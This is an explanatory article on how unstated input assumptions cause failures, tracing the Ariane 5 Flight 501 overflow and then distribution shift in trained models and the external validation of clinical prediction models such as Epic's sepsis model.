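# Unstated input assumptions of machine-learning components and the systems that reuse them

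## How did an unstated input limit destroy Ariane 5?

Each component of a large technical system works properly only for some of the inputs that could reach it. For example, a piece of software may give correct results only for numbers below a certain size. Such a condition is called an input assumption. If the component's makers write the assumption down, anyone who reuses the component can check it against the new conditions. Otherwise, the component can end up in a system whose inputs break the assumption, possibly without anyone noticing until something fails. Software engineers have known about this problem for decades, but it takes a different form in machine learning, where a component's behaviour comes from training on example data and its input assumptions lie in that data.

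Two components exchange data at an interface, which fixes the form of the data and, ideally, its meaning. The component that produces the data is upstream, and the one that takes it as input is downstream. A supplier builds a component and an integrator puts it into a larger system; often these are different companies. A component's operating envelope is the set of input conditions, with their frequencies, under which someone has shown that the component performs as stated. For cars and aircraft, engineers declare operating conditions in an operational design domain. An interface can let through inputs well outside the envelope, and the first flight of Ariane 5 is the classic example of the consequences.

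Ariane 5 was a new European rocket that the French space agency CNES managed for the European Space Agency (ESA). According to ESA's *Flight 501 failure* (1996), it took off from Kourou in French Guiana on 4 June 1996 carrying four scientific satellites. About 30 seconds after lift-off it swerved, broke up and exploded. Gérard Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, put the loss at 1.9 billion French francs, some 370 million dollars, plus a year's delay to the programme. The two agencies appointed a nine-member board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board published its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), on 19 July, and nearly all later writing about the accident relies on it.

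### What happened in flight

The failure began in the inertial reference system, which calculates the rocket's attitude (which way it is pointing) and movement using laser gyroscopes and accelerometers. It sends these figures over a data bus to the downstream on-board computer, which steers by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two inertial units with identical hardware and software, one active and the other running alongside it as a standby. Their design was practically the same as on the older Ariane 4.

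Before lift-off, the unit has to align itself by finding the direction of gravity and, from the Earth's rotation, north. The calculation makes sense only while the rocket stands still at a known position. On the earlier Arianes, engineers nevertheless let it run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode. If the countdown stopped in its last seconds, the ground crew could then restart it without repeating the normal alignment, which took 45 minutes or more and could make them miss a short launch window. They used the feature once, in 1989.

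Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need this feature, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4. The Inquiry Board presumed that the project did so because changing software that worked seemed unwise. On Ariane 5, flight mode started 3 seconds before the main engine ignited, and the rocket lifted off 7.5 seconds after ignition. The alignment function therefore kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, though it served no purpose.

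One of its results was horizontal bias, which indicates how precise the alignment is and depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses. The software computed it as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. On Ariane 4, the value stayed well inside that range because of the rocket's path in its first 40 seconds. Ariane 5 accelerated harder at the start, and its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast. The value exceeded the limit in the standby unit 36.7 seconds after ignition.

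The overflow raised an error, and the unit responded as its specification required for any such error, by reporting a failure on the data bus, storing the circumstances in memory and shutting its processor down. This rule makes sense for a random hardware fault, since a working backup can take over. Here, both units' hardware was still working, but they were running the same software on the same motion. The active unit stopped for the same reason about 0.05 seconds after the standby, so the on-board computer had nothing to switch to.

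After the data was lost, a second fault at the interface caused the rocket to lose control. The failed active unit put a diagnostic bit pattern on the bus, and the on-board computer processed it as flight data. The computer then calculated a large correction for a deviation that had not occurred and drove the nozzles to full deflection. The rocket swung to an angle of more than 20 degrees to the airflow, aerodynamic forces tore the boosters from the main stage, and the self-destruct system fired as designed.

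The Inquiry Board called this chain of events established beyond reasonable doubt. Search teams recovered both inertial units, and investigators found a record of the failure in their memories. Simulations that ran the unit's software with the flight's actual trajectory then reproduced the failure.

### How the limit dropped out of sight

While designing the inertial unit, engineers checked every operation that could cause an overflow error and found seven variables at risk. Protecting a conversion takes processing time, and the unit's computer had a maximum workload target of 80 percent, so they protected only four. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

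The Inquiry Board was a little more critical of the designers' reasoning than commentators, who have tended to call it correct for Ariane 4. The Board found that the designers had not fully understood what values horizontal bias might take when the alignment function kept running after lift-off, and it saw no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. Ariane 4 did stay within the limit, but it seems to have done so partly by luck, or at least without an analysis that someone could have repeated for another rocket.

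The justification for leaving the three variables unprotected did not appear in the source code. It was somewhere in the project's very large documentation, where the Board said the assumption was "obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". Partners at several contractual levels had agreed to the assumption and to leaving the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the requirements and specification for the inertial unit. The specification therefore contained neither the limit nor the trajectory that would exceed it, so a reader could not compare the two.

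Testing could still have exposed the fault. The supplier tested the unit under vibration and other environmental conditions harsher than those expected on Ariane 5, but nobody tested it with the Ariane 5 countdown and trajectory. Engineers could have done so on the ground by feeding the unit simulated accelerometer signals while rotating it on a turntable. According to the Board, they didn't run this test mainly because the specification did not include the trajectory.

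The other opportunity was the set of full-flight simulations that tested the rocket's control system as a whole. The project had at first decided to include the real inertial units in these, and reversed the decision in 1992. Purpose-written software modules stood in for them. The engineers had four reasons:

- The units already counted as fully qualified on their own.
- The test electronics could not match the precision of the real measurements.
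- Only a model could simulate the ways in which a unit might fail.
- The unit worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6.

The Inquiry Board accepted all of this as technically valid but still thought the decision was a mistake. A system test has to verify the system for its particular application, and it was risky to assume that earlier qualification, or earlier use on Ariane 4, had already verified the inertial unit for Ariane 5. A software simulation of a component reproduces the behaviour its developers know about, so it would be unlikely to include an overflow that nobody expected.

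There was also an organisational reason. De Dalmau and Gigou explained in *Ariane-5*, an article in ESA's bulletin of February 1997, that the programme had treated each piece of equipment as a single item, with its software as part of the hardware. Such software appeared only in the equipment's functional specifications, and people elsewhere in the project knew too little about its detailed design or its effects on other software.

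### What the Board recommended

The Inquiry Board observed that the unit's specification listed no operational restrictions arising from how its makers chose to build it. The Board wanted such a "declaration of limitation" to be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and held that one would have shown that the unit did not comply with the Ariane 5 trajectory. Such a declaration covers more than ordinary requirements. Nobody had required horizontal bias to stay below 32,767. That limit was a by-product of a design choice, and the supplier was best placed to know it.

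Four of the Board's fourteen recommendations bear directly on input assumptions. In R5, the Board told the project to review all flight software, identify every implicit assumption about the values that equipment supplies, check those assumptions against the restrictions on the equipment's use, and verify the range of every internal and communication variable. In R4, it called for a qualification review of each item of equipment containing software, with all restrictions on use made explicit to the reviewers. In R10, it called for trajectory data to be included in specifications and test requirements. In R3, it recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending its best estimate, even after an assumption has failed.

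In its public response, *Ariane 501* (1996), ESA undertook to follow all the recommendations. Information about how a unit behaves, both normally and in failure, would go up from the equipment level to the system level, and information about how the rocket would use the unit in flight would come down. De Dalmau and Gigou added that the project would register all the "flight-domain limitations" of software it had already developed. This is the sensible reading of R5 and R10 together, because a written limit is useful only alongside a written trajectory, and here the two belonged to different organisations.

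### The dispute over the lesson

Software researchers took up the report within months and disagreed about its lesson. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, blamed the reuse of the software without a contract. Under design by contract, every software module should state precisely what it requires of its inputs (its preconditions) and what it guarantees in return (its postconditions). They proposed adding one line at the head of the conversion routine, requiring horizontal bias to be no larger than a named maximum. They thought this would "probably" have saved the rocket. The check might have failed visibly during testing. More important, in their view, the requirement would have appeared in the code and in the documentation that tools extract from it, and any competent test team would have compared every call with every precondition.

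Ken Garlington, who had worked on flight-control software for American fighter aircraft since 1984, thought that "probably" was unjustified. His draft *Critique of "The lessons of Ariane"* (Garlington, 1997) lists what would have had to go right. A programmer would have had to write the precondition, and write it correctly, for an event that the team considered improbable. Reviewers with the right expertise would have had to read the code, although senior system engineers often prefer documents in English. They would have had to pick this condition out of a great many and trace the calculation of horizontal bias back through the software to find its possible range. They would also have needed the Ariane 5 flight profile, which the partners had deliberately left out.

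He also noticed that the proposed line set an upper limit but no lower one, although a value below −32,768 would have caused the same failure. The mistake is small and easy to fix, but it is a little awkward in an example of precise specification written by experts who already knew what had gone wrong.

Garlington's objection about testing seems decisive. Tests with Ariane 4 flight data would never have violated the precondition, so the check would have passed every time. It is also not clear that leaving the check on in flight would have helped. Jézéquel and Meyer themselves doubted that the unit's processor had enough spare capacity to run it. The unit did detect the overflow, but it lacked a sensible response, which a precondition would not have supplied.

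Dewar, an advocate of Ada, the programming language of the inertial unit, argued more generally that a disaster like this is a chain of events, and that breaking any link would have prevented it. Jézéquel published that comment on a web page with his own reply to Garlington, in which he conceded a good deal. He wrote that contracts alone are neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, but that a component's specification must be checked before the component is reused in a new context. Garlington could have agreed with that, since he had argued that a complete system test with the real units would very likely have found the fault, whatever language the code was in.

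Le Lann, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, argued that the failure was a system engineering fault, not a software fault, because the conversion routine was correct for the specification its programmers had received. If the project had built the same conversion into a chip, also with a 16-bit result, the flight would have failed in the same way, and an inquiry would presumably have blamed the hardware. The range of a variable that depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity is determined by physics and the mission, so the engineers responsible for the whole system have to specify it. They should have asked for the possible values on Ariane 5 and sized the memory accordingly. He also considered the on-board computer's acceptance of diagnostic data a system fault, since nobody had shown that the computer would steer correctly when an upstream unit sent faulty values.

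The thought experiment with the chip is persuasive about who was responsible for the range. But Ariane offers no evidence for or against Le Lann's own remedy, a method of proving a system's design correct before anyone builds it. Le Lann's group had developed a proof method of the kind he recommended, and Meyer's company made Eiffel, the language in which he and Jézéquel wrote their precondition. Nuseibeh (1997), in *Ariane 5*, joked that people diagnosed the failure according to their specialty. Programmers saw a programming error, designers a design error, and testers a lack of tests. He thought they were all right, and added that the decision to leave the variable unprotected was correct when the engineers made it but became wrong when the requirements changed, and nobody went back to it.

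Of these counterfactuals, the one about system testing has the best support, because simulations after the flight reproduced the failure. The claims for a written limit, including the Board's, rest on argument, though the argument is reasonable if stated modestly. Someone had to compare the unit's limit with the new rocket's trajectory. Writing the limit down makes that comparison possible but doesn't ensure that anyone makes it.

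### From a range to a distribution

The programmers of the inertial unit wrote its conversion step and chose 16 bits for the result. A learned component is a part of a larger system that gets its behaviour from training on data, so nobody writes the corresponding steps. Its makers collect training data, which are example inputs commonly paired with the right outputs, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the examples. They then measure how well the model does on test data, which are examples kept out of training. The result is usually an average, such as 95 percent correct, and strictly applies only to inputs like those in the test data.

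The condition "like those" is harder to check than "between −32,768 and 32,767". A range gives only the lowest and highest values, while a distribution describes which inputs occur, in what combinations and how often. A model's training data may include people of every age from 0 to 90 and every weight from 3 to 150 kilograms, but no two-year-old who weighs 90 kilograms. Checking age and weight separately against those ranges would not catch such a record.

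The definition of an operating envelope has to include the frequencies of inputs, because a change in frequencies can make a model's outputs less reliable even when every individual input is familiar. Suppose a model that inspects photographs of machine parts flags 90 percent of the defective parts and, wrongly, 10 percent of the good ones. The supplier tests it on 1,000 photographs, half of them of defective parts. It flags 450 defective parts and 50 good ones, so nine flags in ten are right. The integrator then installs it on a production line where 10 parts in 1,000 are defective. In every 1,000 parts, it now flags 9 defective parts and 99 good ones, so about one flag in twelve is right. Each of those photographs could have come from the test data, so no limit on individual inputs would have revealed the problem.

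The limit in the Ariane software was a number. It was in the wrong place, and the people who needed it didn't look, but an engineer with the code and the trajectory could have compared the two. Engineers who reuse a trained model usually have no such number to check. The model's makers can fix the size of an image or the length of a text, but the model may still perform badly on inputs within those limits.

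The other difference is what happens when an input falls outside the assumed limits. On Ariane 5, the overflow raised an error in the inertial unit, and the response to that error caused the disaster. A trained model given an unfamiliar input in the right format normally does the same arithmetic as always and returns an answer that looks like any other. In this respect it is less like the inertial unit than the on-board computer, which received a diagnostic pattern instead of attitude data, raised no error, and sent the nozzles a well-formed command.

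## Why does a trained model come without an input specification?

A component in ordinary software often comes with a short description that includes its input conditions. *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025), a textbook for software engineers, compares two functions. One calculates tax deductions. Its description names the part of the US tax code to follow and requires income to be a positive number, so one programmer can write the function and another can use it without reading the code. The other is a speech recogniser with a one-line description: return the text spoken in the audio file. That line states the purpose, but not which recordings the function can handle or how many wrong words are too many.

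Kästner argues that developers use machine learning precisely because they don't know how to specify the function. Nobody can list the sound patterns that make up the word "seven" for every voice, room and microphone, so the supplier collects recordings with transcripts and trains a model on them. For the same reason, nobody can list the sound patterns that the finished model will correctly recognize as "seven", so the supplier can offer a test score instead.

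### What a test score covers

Write x for an input, such as an image, and y for the right answer. A distribution P gives each pair of input and answer a probability p(x, y). The loss ℓ(f(x), y) is a number for how bad the answer of model f is. In the simplest case, it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected loss under P is the average over all pairs, weighted by their probabilities:

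R(P) = Σ p(x, y) × ℓ(f(x), y)

With the simple loss, this is just the model's error rate. P stands for the distribution behind the supplier's training and test data. The integrator will use the model under a deployment distribution Q, and needs to know a different average:

R(Q) = Σ q(x, y) × ℓ(f(x), y)

The model is the same in both formulas, and only the weights differ.

A supplier can estimate R(P) from a sample, and the textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification* calculates how large the sample must be. If the test examples are drawn at random from P and played no part in building the model, about 10,000 of them put the measured error rate within one percentage point of R(P) with 95 percent confidence. A more cautious calculation, which avoids a large-sample approximation, gives about 15,000. This guarantee holds for any model and any P, but developers weaken it if they try many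 models on the same test set, because the one they pick may have scored well by chance. The guarantee also covers only P, so even a million test examples, enough to determine R(P) almost exactly, would leave R(Q) unknown.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes such a test as a contract about a model's overall performance on future data from P. The contract that Jézéquel and Meyer proposed for the Ariane software was different because a program could check it on every call. Whether inputs come from P is mostly a property of the whole collection of inputs, and an integrator needs some description of P to check it.

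### Covariate, label and concept shift

A joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

Here p(x) is how often each input occurs, and p(y | x) is the probability of each answer for a given input. p(y) is how often each answer occurs, and p(x | y) is the probability of each input for a given answer. Researchers classify distribution shifts by which of these factors changes. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives the usual definitions.

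In covariate shift ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable), p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. For example, a camera system may receive more night images than before, but the right answer for any given image stays the same. In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. This happened to the machine-parts model when it moved to a production line with far fewer defective parts, assuming the defects looked the same.

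In concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same input has a different right answer or different probabilities for each answer. The chapter's examples include the criteria for diagnosing mental illness, which doctors periodically revise, and the names of soft drinks, which vary across the United States.

Concept shift can be impossible to detect from the inputs. In the chapter's extreme case, the labels "cat" and "dog" swap overnight. The pictures stay the same, but a classifier is now wrong wherever it used to be right. Without some assumption about how P and Q are related, nobody can guarantee anything about R(Q). Less extreme concept shift seems to be common. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites evidence that concept shift is the main cause of lost performance across a wide range of real shifts.

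Real cases usually mix the types. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, trained a model to predict from census data whether a person has a job. It was right 70 percent of the time in West Virginia, where the training data came from, and 61 percent of the time in Maryland. Their method splits such a drop into three parts:

- Maryland may have more people of the kinds that the model already found difficult in West Virginia. Developers can then retrain it on the old data with those people counted more heavily.
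- People with the same characteristics may have different chances of a job in the two states. This is concept shift, and it calls for new labelled data or additional input variables.
- Maryland may have people of kinds that were rare or absent in West Virginia, and somebody has to survey them.

The method needs labelled data from Maryland, so it can explain a loss but can't predict one for a state that has no labelled data.

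### Recomputing a score for a new site

Suppose a supplier sells a detector that decides whether a camera image contains a pedestrian. It is right on 95 percent of day images and 70 percent of night images. The supplier validates it on a test set with 90 percent day images and 10 percent night images:

0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5 percent

An integrator then installs it at a depot that works mostly at night, where the mix is 40 percent day and 60 percent night:

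0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 70 = 80 percent

The detector is as accurate as before on each kind of image, but its overall error rate has risen from 7.5 to 20 percent. An integrator can calculate the new rate from the separate results for day and night and the local mix of images, but not from the original overall accuracy of 92.5 percent alone.

Importance weighting is the general form of this calculation. Under covariate shift, each test example gets the weight q(x)/p(x), which is how many times as common that input is at the new site as at the original one. Since p(x) × q(x)/p(x) = q(x), the weighted average over P equals the ordinary average over Q. At the depot, each day image gets a weight of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and each night image gets a weight of 0.6/0.1, or 6. Developers can use the same weights in training. They rarely know p(x) and q(x) for inputs as complicated as images, but they can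 estimate the ratio by training a second classifier to tell the two sites' inputs apart. This requires a sample of inputs from both sites but no labels from the new one.

Large weights make the result less certain. In a test set of 10,000 images, only 1,000 would be night images, and because these now dominate the score, its margin of error grows from about 0.5 to about 1.7 percentage points. The calculation also assumes that night at the depot looks like night in the test set. If the supplier photographed well-lit streets and the depot yard is dark, the 70 percent figure does not apply to the depot.

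Suppose that a fifth of the depot's images are foggy, and that nobody tested the detector in fog. If the other images keep the 40/60 mix, 32 percent of all images show clear days and 48 percent show clear nights. Together they contribute 0.32 × 95 + 0.48 × 70 = 64 percentage points to the score. The foggy images could add anything from 0 to 20 points, so the true score lies between 64 and 84 percent. Reweighting can't narrow this range, because p(x) is zero for fog and the weight q(x)/p(x) is therefore undefined.

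An integrator might not notice the problem, because the weighted sum over the supplier's data still produces a number. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, proved that this number is lower than the true expected loss whenever deployment includes inputs that training lacked, because the sum leaves out the loss on those inputs. At the depot, it would give an error rate of 16 percent, which is correct only if the detector never makes a mistake in fog. Rescaling the weights to add up to one gives 20 percent, which amounts to assuming that fog is no harder than the average of the other conditions.

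Fang and colleagues consider such gaps now more common than full coverage. Their method handles the missing inputs separately, using a small set of labelled examples from the new site. This is sensible, but someone has to collect images in fog and label them.

Gaps in training data can be hard to notice. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students as the healthy comparison. A model could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet. The training data contained no healthy older men, whom the test would have to distinguish from the sick.

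### What would a guarantee require?

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, looked for a limit on the error at a new site that doesn't depend on labelled data from there. Their result applies to models that answer yes or no and that come from some class H of possible models, for example all neural networks of a certain design. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the samples grow, it is:

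R(Q) ≤ R(P) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The error at the new site is at most the sum of the error at the old site, half the distance between the two sets of inputs, and the combined error of the best single model for both sites.

An integrator can estimate R(P) well from the supplier's test score. The distance d(P, Q) is harder to estimate. Any two models in H disagree at some rate under P and at some rate under Q, and d(P, Q) is twice the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs of models. Developers can approximate it from unlabelled inputs, again by training a classifier to tell the sites apart, but either the integrator or the supplier needs a sample of the other's inputs.

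The last term, λ, is the main obstacle. It is the smallest sum of error under P and error under Q that any model in H achieves. If no model does well at both sites, λ is large, and training on the supplier's data alone is unlikely to produce a model that works at the new site. Measuring λ takes labelled data from the new site, which the integrator doesn't have, so Ben-David and colleagues had to assume that it was small. When cats and dogs swap names, the inputs stay the same and d(P, Q) is zero, but every answer that was right before the swap is wrong after it. Each model's two errors always add up to 100 percent, so λ is 1 and the bound is useless.

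The bound can also be very loose. If two models in H disagree on exactly the night images, they disagree on 10 percent of the supplier's images and 60 percent of the depot's (without fog). Half the distance is then 0.5, and the theorem limits the detector's error to 57.5 percent plus λ, while the actual error is 20 percent. For an integrator, the separate day and night results are far more useful than this guarantee, and the theorem is mainly useful as a list of what one would have to know.

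### Ranges and hidden conventions

If age and weight are each checked against a separate range, a record of a two-year-old who weighs 90 kilograms is accepted. For images, such ranges are almost useless. A colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers, usually from 0 to 255, and both random static and a street scene pass a check that each number is in that range.

Ranges on more meaningful conditions, such as light, rain or distance, work better, but each added condition multiplies the number of combinations. Ten conditions with three levels each give 59,049 combinations, so a test set of 10,000 images has no example of most of them. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that data can never cover every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on the model giving an input between two training examples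 an answer between theirs, a kind of smoothness that some learning methods have difficulty providing.

A list of conditions also contains only those that somebody thought of. A model may depend on conventions in its data that its developers never had a reason to write down, although they belong in a specification as much as day and night do:

- The training images came from particular cameras, with a certain resolution and compression, and another camera may render the same scene differently.
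- A weight of 150 is plausible for an adult in both kilograms and pounds, so a range check won't catch a change of units.
- A speech model learned from some varieties of a language and not others. In Kästner's fictional transcription company, a customer complains that transcripts of speakers of African American vernacular are barely intelligible.
- One database may record a missing measurement as 0, another as 999, and a third as an empty field.
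- The people who labelled the images followed some rule about whether a cyclist, or a person behind a window, counts as a pedestrian.

Several of these produce concept shift even though the world has not changed. If a hospital switches from recording weight in kilograms to pounds, the same number describes a lighter patient, and the correct answer may be different.

### Models with equal scores can behave differently

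Even all of this information and the complete training data wouldn't determine how the model behaves outside P. D'Amour and colleagues showed this by training ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The 50 copies had the same design, data and training procedure, and differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training.

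On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points, so anyone choosing by test score would have considered them interchangeable. On strongly pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images was little help in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

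The drop in the average is ordinary distribution shift. D'Amour and colleagues call the wider spread underspecification. The training data and the test score don't determine which of many equally good models the training will produce, and those models differ on unfamiliar inputs. The increase in spread varied a lot between tests. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in more varied settings, average accuracy fell to 25.9 percent, but the spread was only about twice as large as on comparable ordinary images.

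A larger model trained on far more photographs was more accurate on the pixelated images, at 55.5 percent with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between copies. But on images with very low contrast, the standard deviation was 1.9 points, higher than the smaller model's. D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies varied more in accuracy on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set, though there were only 287 images from that camera.

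These models date from 2020, and image classifiers have improved a great deal since, but the argument doesn't depend on how good the model is. A test on data from P can't distinguish models that differ only outside P. If a supplier retrains a model on the same data and reports the same score, an integrator can't assume the new copy will handle the depot's images as the old one did.

### Can the training data serve as the specification?

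One view, held by the National Academies, is that a learned component's specification is its set of training examples, whereas traditional components have written functional specifications. They add that a specification made of examples is always incomplete. For systems built on large language models, *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes a related practice in which teams turn requirements into "golden" datasets, scoring rubrics and pass thresholds, and run them as tests throughout the system's life. Specifying by example is attractive because a thousand examples with agreed answers are more precise than an instruction to "recognise pedestrians", and a computer can check them.

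Requirements engineers, who work out what a system has to do, see a problem with this. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) applies an older scheme by Zave and Jackson that separates requirements, specification and domain assumptions. The requirements (R) are what people want to be true once the system is running, the specification (S) is what the machine must do, and the domain assumptions (D) are facts about the surroundings that hold whatever the machine does. Engineers have to show that D and S together ensure R, written D, S ⊨ R.

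At the depot, R might be that vehicles don't hit people, and S that the detector reports pedestrians in its images and the vehicle brakes. D would include the type of camera and the absence of fog. If D is false, people can get hurt even though the machine does everything in S. Something similar happened on Ariane 5, where the inertial unit met its specification, but the specification didn't include the rocket's trajectory.

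A learned component's assumptions about its operating environment are hidden in its training data. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) points out that the choice of a training set often contains unstated assumptions about where the system will operate. Developers can test whether a model still works when its environment changes only if someone has defined the expected environment.

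The requirements engineers seem to have the better argument. A dataset without foggy images could mean that the system will never meet fog, that the developers thought fog made no difference, or that they forgot about it. An integrator needs to know which, but can't tell from the images. The experiment with 50 copies of one model is also evidence against treating data as a full specification, since copies trained on the same data behaved differently on unfamiliar inputs. Examples are still useful as an acceptance test, which shows whether a component does what its buyer wants on the cases included.

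The two sides are closer in practice than this suggests. The National Academies also want designers to specify how much training data a component needs and along which "dimensions of variability" it must vary, such as the size, colour and speed of other vehicles. Requirements engineers ask for much the same kind of written data requirement. But the tools for writing such requirements are immature, and the National Academies put better ones first on their list of research gaps. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (Peng, Heyn and Horkoff, 2025) likewise treats specifying models and data as a major challenge for anyone integrating learned components. Kästner warns against idealising ordinary software in this comparison, since its engineers also work with vague or missing specifications and have long built safe systems from unreliable parts.

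Even a careful list of dimensions would rest on a guess that it includes every kind of variation that matters. The National Academies found that nobody can check this guess before deployment, so an integrator may be the first to learn that it is wrong.

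## What happens when a clinical prediction model moves to another hospital?

Medicine has the best measurements of how learned components perform at new sites. A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's risk of having or developing a condition from data such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A company may train one on records from three hospitals and sell it to several hundred. Each hospital records what later happens to its patients, so researchers can compare the predictions with the outcomes.

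An external validation tests a model on patients from a place, time or population that had no part in its development. An internal validation uses patients from the same source as the training data, so it estimates R(P), the expected loss under the supplier's distribution. A hospital considering the model needs to know R(Q), the expected loss under its own distribution.

### Ranking, calibration and alerts

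A model discriminates well if it gives higher scores to patients who have the condition than to patients who don't. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

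The AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so it can stay high while the risks themselves are badly wrong. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and actual outcomes, so about 10 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10 percent should have the event. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland in 2001, its average predicted risk was 5.6 percent, but 4.1 percent of patients died. By 2011, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6 percent and mortality had fallen to 2.8 percent. The AUROC showed no systematic decline over the decade.

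Many models trigger an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, rather than showing clinicians a risk. A lower threshold catches more cases but usually produces more false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition that the model flags, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Positive predictive value falls when the condition is rarer, as it did for the machine-parts model on a production line with few defects.

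### What Epic reported and what hospitals found

The best-studied clinical models come from Epic Systems, an American company whose electronic health records had 41 percent of the US inpatient market in 2025. Its prediction models run inside those records. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, collected 22 external validations covering more than 2.3 million patients. Five models had more than one study, so Patel and colleagues could pool their AUROCs and set them against Epic's own figures:

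| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Pooled external AUROC | Range across sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (transfer to intensive care, or death) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Death within about a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

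Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. All eleven site AUROCs for the sepsis model were below the bottom of Epic's range. The nine from hospitals in a single network ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals with the lowest AUROCs had the highest sepsis rates, at about 12 percent of admissions, compared with less than 5 percent at the two with the highest AUROCs.

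The deterioration index is the counter-example, since its pooled result almost equals Epic's figure, but individual results varied widely. One study of seven hospitals found AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.85, and a study of 500 COVID-19 patients found 0.63. Epic's figure was accurate as an average but would still have misled several of the hospitals that relied on it. For all five models, Patel and colleagues estimated that at least 93 percent of the variation between results reflected real differences between sites rather than chance.

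Moving a model doesn't always reduce its performance much. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review of deep-learning studies with external validation, in which most models did worse on the external data but only about a quarter of the studies reported a drop of more than 0.10.

A model's alert threshold can transfer less well than the model itself. At a threshold of 45, Epic's end-of-life model flagged 63 percent of the patients with advanced cancer who later died, and 38 percent of its flags were correct. Among people over 65 in the general population, the model at the same threshold flagged 23 percent of those who later died, and 22 percent of its flags were correct.

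In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied alerts from version 1 of the model in two county emergency departments in Houston, which used Epic's recommended threshold of 6. Over 145,885 visits, the alerts caught 14.7 percent of sepsis cases within a six-hour window, and 7.6 percent of alerts were correct. The median warning time was zero minutes. Ostermayer and colleagues thought that the patients, who were mostly Hispanic or Black, probably differed from those in Epic's development data. That is plausible, but they did not report how well the model worked for each group. The alert appeared only when a clinician opened the patient's chart, so the way the hospital installed the model may have caused some of the delay.

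### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 of the sepsis model in 2022. It is a different kind of model, and a hospital can tune it by adjusting its parameters on the hospital's own past records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed version 2 through 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. All four had tuned it before switching it on. To compare them, Wong and colleagues found the score at each site that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases:

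| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis encounters excluded by the first-hour rule | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site. Even so, a score of 30 meant a higher risk of sepsis in Michigan than at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its sepsis cases. The AUROC is also a poor guide to the share of alerts that will be false. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

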